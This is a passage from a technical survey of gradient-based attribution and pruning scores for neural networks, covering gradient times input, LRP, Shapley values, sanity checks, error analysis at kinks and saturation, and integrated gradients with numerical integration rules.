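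Shrikumar and colleagues published a version of this argument, and Ancona and colleagues extended it to other nonlinear functions by showing that ε-LRP is always the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its input replaces the slope. For a ReLU that is on, the ratio and the slope are both 1. For a tanh unit with an input of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07, so ε-LRP and gradient times input give different results. For a sigmoid unit, which outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero, the ratio can be very large. Ancona and colleagues found that in this case ε-LRP concentrated relevance on a few pixels and gave no meaningful result.

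Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence as holding for ReLU networks without biases, but it also holds with biases as long as zⱼ includes them. Each bias then absorbs some relevance, so the pixels' shares no longer sum to the output. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that both methods keep only the first-order Taylor terms and leave out the interactions between features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reports that the two methods also gave the same maps in practice.

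### A correct total with wrong parts

Gradient times input can give contributions that sum to the correct output but are individually wrong. The function f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no biases and equals 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The gradients there are 1 and −1, so the contributions are 3 and −2, which sum to 1, consistent with the proof.

| Removed | Output afterwards | Actual drop | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
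| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate for x₁ is three times too large. As x₁ falls from 3, the output falls with it until x₁ reaches 2, where the ReLU switches off. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 0 has no further effect. Shrinking both inputs to zero in proportion never switches the ReLU off, so the estimate for the pair is exact.

The exact drops for the separate removals are 1 and −2, which sum to −1 rather than to the drop from removing both. So a single score per feature can't both match the separate removals and add up to the drop from removing both. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set of n features, the scores sum to the drop from removing the set. None of the methods they studied, including gradient times input and removing one feature at a time, can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n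 unless the network is linear on the task.

*Shapley values*, from game theory, are one compromise. They average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 3, and adding it after x₂ raises it by 1, so its Shapley value is 2. The value of x₂ is −1, and the total is again 1. Neither value equals the effect of removing that feature alone. The computation grows very fast with the number of features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) reports needing 262,144 evaluations per example for a network with just 18 inputs. It also proves that gradient times input gives exact Shapley values if the model is linear and the baseline is zero.

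### Comparisons with exact removal

Researchers have measured the effect of removing parts of an image since at least 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of photographs to see which ones the classification depended on (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*). Ancona and colleagues removed single features instead. They set each one to zero, reran the network, and compared the measured effects with the scores from gradient times input and three related methods.

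For each input, they then drew 100 random sets of n features, removed each set in turn, and calculated the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of the removed features' scores. They repeated this for values of n up to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs per data set. The networks included digit classifiers with four kinds of nonlinear function, two photograph classifiers, and two models that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

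The results depended heavily on the network. For a shallow film-review model, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for nearly every n. Each word apparently contributed independently of the others, so a first-order estimate lost almost no accuracy. For a digit classifier with tanh units, gradient times input matched the effects of removing single features more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. For Inception V3, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score.

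The test measures correlation, which again ignores the overall size of the scores. Exact removal is also an awkward standard for photographs. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, a bicycle missing one pixel is still a bicycle, so removing one pixel can have a tiny effect even when the wheel it belongs to is essential. Ancona and colleagues found that grey patches of different sizes gave different maps, and only the maps from larger patches highlighted the main subject.

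Blacked-out pixels also create edges that the network never saw in training. When Srinivas and Fleuret removed the pixels that several attribution methods rated most salient from ImageNet photographs, VGG-16's output changed about as much as when they removed random pixels. They attribute this to the many scattered artifacts that random removal creates. Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built networks to measure how much such artifacts distort comparisons. They ranked attribution methods by Sensitivity-n and by agreement with the pixels' true relevance. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.81 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.65 when unfamiliar colours triggered erratic outputs. For a test that deletes pixels in order of importance, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.47. Artifacts from removing pixels may therefore partly explain why an attribution method matches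 exact removal poorly.

Shrikumar and colleagues also tested gradient times input in one case where the correct explanation was known. They trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In a correctly classified sequence, gradient times input missed GATA entirely, although the sequence would not belong to the class without it. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with its value for a baseline input, and it found both patterns.

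### Randomising the network

Explanations can also be tested without removing anything. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a network has to depend on what the network learned. They replaced trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. They measured similarity by rank correlation, an index of local visual structure, and the directions of edges, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains.

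Some popular methods failed badly. For example, guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, gives the same map after the last layer's weights are randomized, even though that layer determines the class. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal, and gradient-times-input maps changed by an intermediate amount. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that in the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible however many layers were randomized, and calls the result "not so convincing". *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) similarly reports that when a trained digit classifier was given a handwritten 3, the gradient-times-input maps for various digits all clearly showed a 3.

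But this persistence comes from the input, which is the same before and after. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are zero, the rest are equally bright, and two networks have unrelated gradients. Both maps are zero on the same 80% of pixels. If positive and negative gradients are equally common, the rank correlation between the maps for the same two networks is about 0.98 when the maps show absolute values and about 0 when they keep the signs.

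For gradient times input, a visible outline is a reason for caution when judging heatmaps by eye, but it does not show that the contributions ignore the weights. The contribution of any nonzero pixel changes in exact proportion to its gradient. Passing the test would not show that the contributions are accurate either. For any weights, including random ones, the contributions in a ReLU network without biases sum to the output but can be as wrong as in the example of ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

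Srinivas and Fleuret also object that gradients do not depend on some biases. Adding a constant to the output leaves every gradient unchanged, which is harmless here because the constant does not change the effect of removing a feature. A bias inside a ReLU is more serious because it can change that effect while leaving the gradient the same. If f is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), the contributions at (3, 2) are still 3 and −2, but removing x₁ now lowers the output by 1.5 instead of 1.

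*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) applied the tests to many forms of relevance propagation, using 200 images for each of three networks. The form that equals gradient times input keeps the influence of later layers, but a popular alternative, the α1β0 rule, loses it. The α1β0 rule divides relevance only among inputs that contributed positively, so each backward step multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries. Many such steps in a row act like repeated averaging and turn almost any starting pattern into the same map. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

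Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the layers of an image Transformer greatly changed the maps the model is designed to produce, though this result is not evidence about gradient times input. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline.

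### Relevance as a pruning score

LRP assigns relevance to every unit as it works back to the input, so it can also rank units for deletion. In *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues compared LRP with Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 first-order score. They added up the relevance in each filter, removed the 5% of filters with the lowest totals, retrained, and repeated. They started each backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the correct class, instead of its actual score, so that every example counted equally.

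The table shows accuracy on test images after retraining and the number of multiply-add operations, in billions, that the pruned network performs per image. Yeom and colleagues removed 60% of the filters for the cats and dogs task and 55% for the other tasks.

| Network and images | Unpruned | Weight size | First-order | Relevance | Operations, first-order | Operations, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
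| VGG-16, scenes | 88.6% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.0% | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| VGG-16, events | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 93.3% | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 99.4% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 88.3% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50, events | 96.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 94.2% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 98.4% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 2.4 | 2.9 |

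Pruning by relevance gave the best accuracy every time, by a wide margin on two of the ResNet-50 tasks. But the comparison matched the networks only by number of filters. The networks pruned by relevance needed roughly 20% to 70% more operations than those pruned by the first-order score, because pruning by relevance removed more filters near the output, where each filter takes less computation. The gap would probably be smaller at equal computation.

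The gap was larger without retraining. Yeom and colleagues pruned ImageNet networks for three randomly chosen classes, using ten images per class to compute the scores. Relevance beat the first-order score by up to 10 percentage points on VGG-16 and by up to 52 on ResNet-50. One reason may be that relevance rankings depend less on which examples are used. In small test networks, Yeom and colleagues computed each score from different sets of ten examples per class and compared the 250 top-ranked neurons. On average, the top 250 from two sets overlapped by 93% to 94% with relevance, but by only 46% to 51% with the first-order score.

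None of this shows that relevance propagation in general is better than a first-order estimate, since one form of it is a first-order estimate. With ε-LRP in a ReLU network, the relevance of an activation is the activation times the gradient of the class score. The 2016 pruning score differs only in using the gradient of the loss and taking the absolute value. Yeom and colleagues used the α1β0 rule, which Sixt and colleagues later found gives nearly the same result whichever class is being explained. The rule may still work well for pruning because a filter that carries a strong signal for several classes is worth keeping, whereas an explanation has to distinguish between the classes.

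These results are for convolutional networks, and the theory behind them does not carry over directly to Transformers. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so the exact-sum proof and the equivalence with ε-LRP no longer hold. In the earlier example of x₁x₂, the contributions sum to twice the output. The attention-head score of Michel and colleagues is still a valid first-order estimate for each head, because it needs only a gradient, but these scores are not guaranteed to add up to the output.

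## How flat regions, kinks and large changes make the estimate wrong

A first-order estimate can be badly wrong for a single part, even with everything else left in place. When one number moves from its present value to its baseline,

exact effect = displacement × average slope along the way

The estimate uses the same displacement, but it replaces the average slope with the slope at the start. The remainder is therefore

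remainder = displacement × (average slope − slope at the start)

A large displacement makes the estimate worse because it multiplies any difference between the local slope and the average slope over the displacement, and also gives the slope more room to change. For a component with many values, such as the output of an attention head, the same formulas hold if the slope is measured in the direction of the change.

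### Flat regions

The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope at any point is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). With a baseline of 0, removing x brings the output to 0.5.

From x = 0.5, the output drops by 0.1225. The slope there is 0.235, so the estimated drop is 0.1175, about 4% too small. From x = 5, the output drops by 0.4933. The slope there is 0.0066, so the estimated drop is 0.033, about a fifteenth of the true value.

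| x | Exact drop | Estimate, slope at x | Estimate, slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1225 | 0.1175 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.033 | 1.25 |

Saturation can also reverse the ranking of inputs. Removing an input of 5 has four times the effect of removing an input of 0.5, but the estimated effect is less than a third as large. The estimate peaks at about 0.22 near x = 1.5 and then falls toward zero, while the exact drop keeps growing. Such reversals were mostly absent from Mozer and Smolensky's small test, where all four inputs acted through the same units.

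In a language model, an attention weight controls how much information one token takes from another. Kramár and colleagues point out that this weight also follows a sigmoid when only one of the competing tokens varies.

### The end that supplies the slope

The last column of the table uses the slope at the baseline, 0.25. For x = 5 this gives an estimated drop of 1.25, which is impossible for a function that stays between 0 and 1. The estimate for the same function can therefore be far too small or far too large, depending on which end the expansion starts from.

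Pruning and attribution normally use the slope at each part's current value, because one backward pass gives that slope for every part. Using the slope at the point where the part has been removed would take much more computation, because each part would need its own run of the network with only that part missing. That run would already give the exact effect of removing the part.

The slope at the midpoint often gives a better estimate than the slope at either end. For x = 2, the slope at 1 gives an estimated drop of 0.393, which is 0.012 too large. The average of the two end estimates is 0.355, which is 0.026 too small. For a gently curving function, numerical integration theory predicts that the second error will be about −2 times the first. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives the same factor for swapped activations, on what it calls mirrored sets of examples. The factor holds only to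 leading order. For x = 5, the midpoint estimate is 0.351 and the average of the end estimates is 0.642, so the two errors are about the same size.

### Large and small displacements

Moving the baseline closer to the current value usually makes the estimate more accurate, but not if the function is flat at the baseline. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2022) use the function t² + k³ at t = 2 and k = 3. Setting t to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting k to zero lowers it by 27. The gradients are also 4 and 27, so gradient times input estimates these decreases as 8 and 81.

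For any power tⁿ, gradient times input is n times the exact drop, so the absolute error shrinks as t approaches zero but the relative error does not.

Ying and colleagues use their example to argue against plain gradients. They rewrite the function at that point as 2t + 9k, take 2 and 9 as the true importances, and object that the gradients have a different ratio. But if importance means the effect of removal, the plain gradients are exactly right here, though only because t² happens to equal its derivative at t = 2 and k³ happens to equal its derivative at k = 3.

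Zhang and Wang measured how the error varies with the replacement in language models. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the median error was 7.4% when the replacement came from the same prompt with one random token changed, 16.1% when it came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when it was zero. In one run on Pythia-1B, another small model, the displacements were unusually large and the median error reached 42.6%. But when Pythia-410M had to identify the right name in a sentence, the median error was lower with zeros (9.4%) than with values from another prompt (13.3%).

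### Kinks

The function ReLU(x − 1) is 0 up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. At x = 3 its output is 2, so removing x lowers the output by 2. The gradient there is 1, so the estimated drop is 1 × 3 = 3.

The general rule follows from adding up the two straight pieces. Let x be the present value, b the baseline and k the position of the kink, with slope s on the side of x and slope r on the side of b. Then

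exact drop = s(x − k) + r(k − b)

estimated drop = s(x − b)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

overestimate = (s − r) × (k − b)

or the jump in slope times the distance from the kink to the baseline. In the example, this is 1 × 1 = 1.

The formula does not include the distance from the current value to the kink. At x = 101, the estimate is 101 and the exact drop is 100, a 1% error. At x = 1.1, the estimate is 1.1 and the exact drop is 0.1, so the estimate is eleven times the exact drop. Units that are barely active therefore have the largest relative errors.

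A unit that is off can have the opposite problem. If an experimenter replaces x = 0.5 with 3, the output rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 0.5 is 0, so the estimated change is 0. A value taken from another input can easily switch a unit on.

The second derivative of ReLU(x − 1) is zero on both sides of the kink, so measuring the Hessian at x = 3 does not reveal the error. Smoothing the kink does not help much. The function ln(1 + e¹⁰⁽ˣ⁻¹⁾)/10 is almost identical to ReLU(x − 1) except near x = 1. Its second derivative at x = 3 is about 0.00000002, and the first-order estimate is still wrong by 1.

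This weakens one reason Molchanov and colleagues gave in 2016 for neglecting the remainder, that ReLU "encourages a smaller second order term". The second-order term of a ReLU network's output score is zero between kinks, but the remainder is not. Their formula for the remainder, ½f″(ξ)d², requires the slope to change smoothly everywhere between the present value and zero. For ReLU(x − 1), the formula gives a remainder of zero for any ξ except the kink, where f″ does not exist.

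The argument is also incomplete for a loss, which usually curves even where the network's scores do not. The rank correlations that Molchanov and colleagues measured between their estimates and the effects of exact removal support their method better. These correlations were high in some networks, so the neglected remainders cannot have changed the order of the feature maps much in those networks.

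### Many kinks in a deep network

When a displacement crosses several kinks, each kink contributes an error equal to the jump in slope there times the kink's distance from the baseline. These errors can cancel or add up. Deeper networks can produce more of them, because the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly the gradient changes with the input in untrained networks. They used networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

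Their explanation treats the gradient as a sum over paths from a unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every ReLU on it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs turns on half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are on for both. Half of the units that are on for the first input are then also on for the second, so each layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. For random weights, this share is the correlation between the two gradients:

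correlation = 1/2ᴸ

where L is the number of layers between the unit and the output. After ten layers it is about 0.001.

If the slope varies like noise along the path to the baseline, a first-order estimate is nearly useless. Suppose the path crosses 100 pieces of equal length, each with a slope of +1 or −1 at random. The true change depends on the average slope, which typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, but the estimate uses the starting slope, which always has a magnitude of 1. The estimate is typically around ten times too large, and its sign is right only slightly more than half the time.

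The problem is probably less severe in trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed only random starting weights and expected the problem to shrink during training. Their calculation also compares two typical inputs, which may differ far more than a network's states before and after one unit is removed. Noisy gradients could explain the poor results that Ancona and colleagues got for Inception V3, but there are other possible causes.

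In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) tested trained image classifiers by repeatedly blurring the least salient pixels and changing the others in the direction that raised a chosen class's probability. They recomputed the gradient at each step. Some photographs reached a high probability almost at once with the original gradient. Others reached it with the recomputed gradients, but only after half or three-quarters of the image was blurred.

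In a photograph with two dogs, the original gradient highlighted both dogs for each of the classes "English springer" and "Border collie". The recomputed gradients highlighted a different dog for each class. This is weak evidence because the paper shows only eight images and its main test is whether the maps look sensible.

### What later architectures changed

Skip connections make gradients less noisy. A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. In Balduzzi and colleagues' model, the part of the gradient that bypasses the ReLUs is the same for every input, and half of the part that passes through them is shared between any two inputs. If the two parts are equally large, the shared fraction at each layer is (1 + ½)/2 = ¾, so the correlation between gradients at different inputs is (3/4)ᴸ after L layers. After ten layers it is 0.056,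 compared with 0.001 without skip connections.

The correlation still shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, L. Adding batch normalisation and multiplying each layer's contribution by a constant β slows the decline to roughly 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer network, the predicted correlation is 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1.

Balduzzi and colleagues then compared convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, with and without skip connections, on CIFAR-10 photographs. In both two-layer networks, they could see groups of images with related gradients. At 50 layers, these groups remained clear in the network with skip connections but had disappeared in the one without them.

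Transformers also have skip connections, and many language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU in place of ReLU. Zhang and Wang note that much of the path from a neuron to the output is now linear or nearly linear. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1% for attention heads, 4.3% for neurons measured after their nonlinear function, and 35.2% for neurons measured before it.

Comparing the last two figures shows how much error comes from a neuron's own nonlinear function. Replacing the neuron's input with its value from another prompt has exactly the same effect as replacing its output with the matching value, but the estimates differ because the one made at the input treats that function as a straight line. The function therefore seems to cause most of the error in estimates made at the input, although the two medians come from different samples.

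Zhang and Wang conclude nearly the opposite, that the rest of the network is the main source of error. They found almost no correlation (0.04) between the second derivative of a neuron's own function and that of the whole network. But the chain rule multiplies the neuron's second derivative by the gradient at its output, which varies greatly from neuron to neuron. Leaving out this gradient could make the correlation weak even if the neuron's own function caused most of the error.

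Errors are also unevenly spread across components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2. Depth may partly explain this. Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the second derivatives change along the path to the replacement. In GPT-2, their estimate fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, where little of the network remains downstream. In Gemma-2-2B, it did not fall steadily.

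### The choice of output measure

The last steps of a network can also add curvature. A classifier or language model computes a raw score for each answer, called a *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities. With two possible answers, the probability of the right one is the sigmoid of its logit minus the other's. A researcher can measure the effect of a removal on the logits, the probability, its logarithm, or the loss, which is usually minus that logarithm.

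Suppose a part linearly adds 4 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. Removing it lowers the difference from 6 to 2 in one case and from −2 to −6 in another.

| Measure | 6 to 2, exact drop | 6 to 2, estimate | −2 to −6, exact drop | −2 to −6, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.117 | 0.420 |
| Log-probability | 0.124 | 0.010 | 3.88 | 3.52 |

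The estimate for the logit difference is exact in both cases. When the model is confident and right, the estimates for probability and log-probability are about twelve times too small. When it favours the wrong answer, the estimated drop in probability is 0.420, which is more than the starting probability of 0.119. The log-probability is nearly linear in this case, so its estimate is only 9% too small.

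Estimates of the loss have the same errors as estimates of the log-probability, with the sign reversed. This matters for pruning because a well-trained classifier gives the correct class a probability close to 1 on most training examples, where the loss is almost flat.

Attribution papers often avoid the problem by explaining logits. Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores, as do Sarpong and Commey. For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by parts of the model that raise both answers' logits equally. They warn that it can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. In one of their examples, a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability, which saturates after layer 18.

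The choice of output metric also changes the exact effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced activations in GPT-2 XL and reran it to find where the model recalls facts. Their measure of how strongly the effects favoured the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. A first-order estimate that matched one result exactly would therefore disagree with the other.

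In practice, the choice of measure may matter less than in the two-answer example. Zhang and Wang compared five measures for 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 33.3% for the raw logit, 38.9% for the logit difference, and 40.9% for probability, log-probability and loss, each with an uncertainty of about 5 or 6 percentage points. They attribute the similar errors to the small size of the changes, over which the curves from logit to probability and loss are almost straight.

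### Dividing the higher-order terms among features

Beyond the first order, a Taylor term either contains only one feature's displacement, as in ½hᵢᵢdᵢ², or is an interaction term that contains several, as in hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* compares fourteen attribution methods by which of these terms they keep and how they divide them among the features.

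If the expansion is around the current input, removing one feature leaves the others unchanged, so all the interaction terms are zero. The error for a single removal then comes only from that feature's own higher-order terms.

A method whose attributions must add up to the total change has to divide the interaction terms among the features. The framework requires each term to go only to the features involved in it, and the shares to add up to the whole term. Shapley values split each term equally among those features. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients between the baseline and the input, splits it in proportion to each feature's power in the term. For a term in d₁²d₂, Shapley values give each feature half, while integrated gradients gives two-thirds to the first feature and one-third to the second.

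*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, a later version of the framework, gives the example of a model that recognises a study room:

f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the output is 5.

| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
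| Removing one object | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Shapley values | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

As in the earlier example of x₁x₂, gradient times input matches each removal exactly, but its total counts the interaction more than once.

The later version expands the function at the baseline instead of the input, which changes what counts as an interaction. If we start from an empty room, the book's own effect is 3 and the remaining 2 is an interaction, so removing the book removes both. The earlier version therefore describes the measurement as a feature's own terms, while the later one describes the same measurement as own terms plus interactions.

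Moving the expansion point from the input to the baseline causes a problem for gradient times input, which the later version still describes as a feature's own first-order term. At the baseline, those terms are 3, 0 and 0, but gradient times input uses the gradient at the input and gives 5, 2 and 2.

Under the framework, baselines should also displace every feature by a similar amount, unlike a black baseline, which favours bright pixels. One suggested method averages over baselines that differ from the input by small random amounts. Small displacements make a Taylor approximation more accurate, but a slightly noisy image still contains the object whose absence the baseline should represent, so the attributions no longer measure the effect of removing that object.

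Both versions assume that a Taylor expansion with enough terms can approximate the network. For ReLU networks, which have kinks, they replace the ReLU with a smooth version. But extra terms help only if the series converges at the other end of the displacement. For the smooth version of ReLU(x − 1) given earlier, the series around x = 3 converges only to a distance of about 2.02, just past the bend, so it doesn't reach the baseline, which is 3 away.

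The sigmoid has no sharp bend, but its Taylor series around 0 converges only when x is within π of 0. At x = 5, keeping one, two, three and four nonzero terms gives estimated drops of 1.25, −1.35, 5.16 and −11.31, while the exact drop is 0.49.

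## Averaging gradients between the input and the baseline

A first-order estimate is wrong when the slope at the input differs from the average slope between the input and the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed *integrated gradients*, which uses the average slope instead. The method computes the gradient at many points on the straight line between the baseline and the input, averages the results, and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from baseline to input.

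The formula follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let b be the baseline and x the input, and let g(t) = f(b + t(x − b)) be the output at a fraction t of the way from one to the other. Then

f(x) − f(b) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt

By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at b + t(x − b). Integrating each term separately gives

f(x) − f(b) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line)

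The score of feature i is the i-th term of this sum, so the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*. It also holds for ReLU networks, because isolated kinks do not change an integral. If we replace the average gradient with the gradient at the input and set the baseline to zero, the score becomes gradient times input.

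The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives a score of 0, even though setting x to the baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the distance and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the input gives 2 × ½ = 1, the exact drop in output.

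Sundararajan and colleagues also used the scores to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### How many gradients the average needs

In practice, a sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into K equal steps and take the gradient at the endpoint of each step closer to the input. The gradient changes within a step by an amount roughly proportional to the step's length, so the error of the average falls only as 1/K. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an error bound with this rate and chooses the points that minimize it.

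Taking the gradient in the middle of each step is more accurate. If the slope rises steadily within a step, the errors from the two halves of the step cancel. For smooth functions, the error falls as 1/K². The table gives the errors for the sigmoid with x = 5 and a baseline of 0, where the exact drop is 0.4933.

| Gradients | Error, end of each step | Error, middle of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.460 | −0.14279 |
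| 2 | −0.301 | −0.00442 |
| 5 | −0.122 | +0.00027 |
| 10 | −0.061 | +0.00007 |

Going from 5 gradients to 10 halves the error in the middle column and cuts the error in the right column to about a quarter. Two midpoint gradients give a smaller error than 100 gradients at the ends of the steps, which still leave an error of 0.006.

Kinks remove this advantage. For ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 3, the exact drop is 2, and midpoint sums with 1, 2, 4 and 8 gradients give 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875. The error halves each time the number of gradients doubles, instead of falling to a quarter, because one step always contains the kink and the single gradient used for that step is wrong on one side of it.

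For a quadratic function, the gradient at the midpoint between the input and the baseline gives the exact change in output. The slope of a quadratic changes linearly along the line, and the average of a linear function over an interval is its value in the middle. With the loss L(a) = 3a + a² from the first worked example, removing a = 0.5 changes the loss by exactly −1.75. The slope at the midpoint, 0.25, is 3.5, and 3.5 × (−0.5) = −1.75, whereas using the slope at 0.5 gave an estimate of −2.0. A Taylor expansion around the midpoint also shows this, because the quadratic term is equal at both ends and cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

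Averaging gradients at more points gives exact attributions for polynomials of higher degree. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use Gauss–Legendre integration, which computes the average gradient exactly from m specially placed and weighted points if the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. They built a network for graph data entirely from polynomials. Exact attribution takes 4 gradients for a network with three blocks, and each further block doubles that number. Such a network cannot contain ReLUs or standard normalisation, so the method does not help with most existing models.

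*Whose Effect Is It?* tests midpoint gradients in language models. Each trial replaced a model's internal state just before the output with the state from another input. The exact effect of this replacement is known because it equals the effect of changing the whole input. One estimate of the effect used the gradient at the original state, and another used the gradient at the midpoint. Each test set contained every pair of inputs in both directions, so averaging the original-state estimates used the gradients at both ends of the line. As explained earlier, the midpoint error should then be about −½ times the error of the averaged original-state estimates. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases across thirteen models, and the median ratio of the midpoint error to the other was −0.52. The midpoint estimate was typically within 0.05% to 3.8% of the exact effect, depending on the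 model.

This is a favourable case because only a normalisation step and a linear layer follow the state. The approximation was less accurate on a fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, which also squashes its final scores. The known ratio makes it possible to cancel the leading error by adding one-third of the original-state estimate to two-thirds of the midpoint estimate. This combination is Simpson's rule from numerical integration.

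Users of integrated gradients usually take many more points. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradients to approximate the integral within 5%, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. The final calculation in *XU-RS* (2026) compared a prompt with 128 baselines and took 73,216 gradients. Some of these gradients may be unnecessary. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that two better summation rules converged markedly faster than the one-end rule, although Gaussian processes are usually smoother than neural networks.

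Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the output difference and increasing K if they do not. The check can miss errors that cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, a single gradient at the input gives scores of 2 and −2. Their total is 0, as it should be, but the correct scores are 1 and −1.

### Dividing a total and removing one feature

When only one value changes, the integral gives the exact effect of the change, but rerunning the network once gives the same result with less computation. Integrated gradients is useful because it scores all the features from the same set of gradients, which requires changing them all together. The scores divide the joint effect among the features, so a feature's score need not equal the effect of removing that feature alone.

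For f = x₁x₂, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) consists of the points (2t, 3t) for t from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3t, which averages 1.5, so the score of x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2t, which averages 1, so the score of x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The scores correctly add up to 6, the change in f between the two points, but removing either feature alone also lowers f by 6.

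The table compares this case with three others. Each cell gives the value for x₁ and then for x₂, with a baseline of zero.

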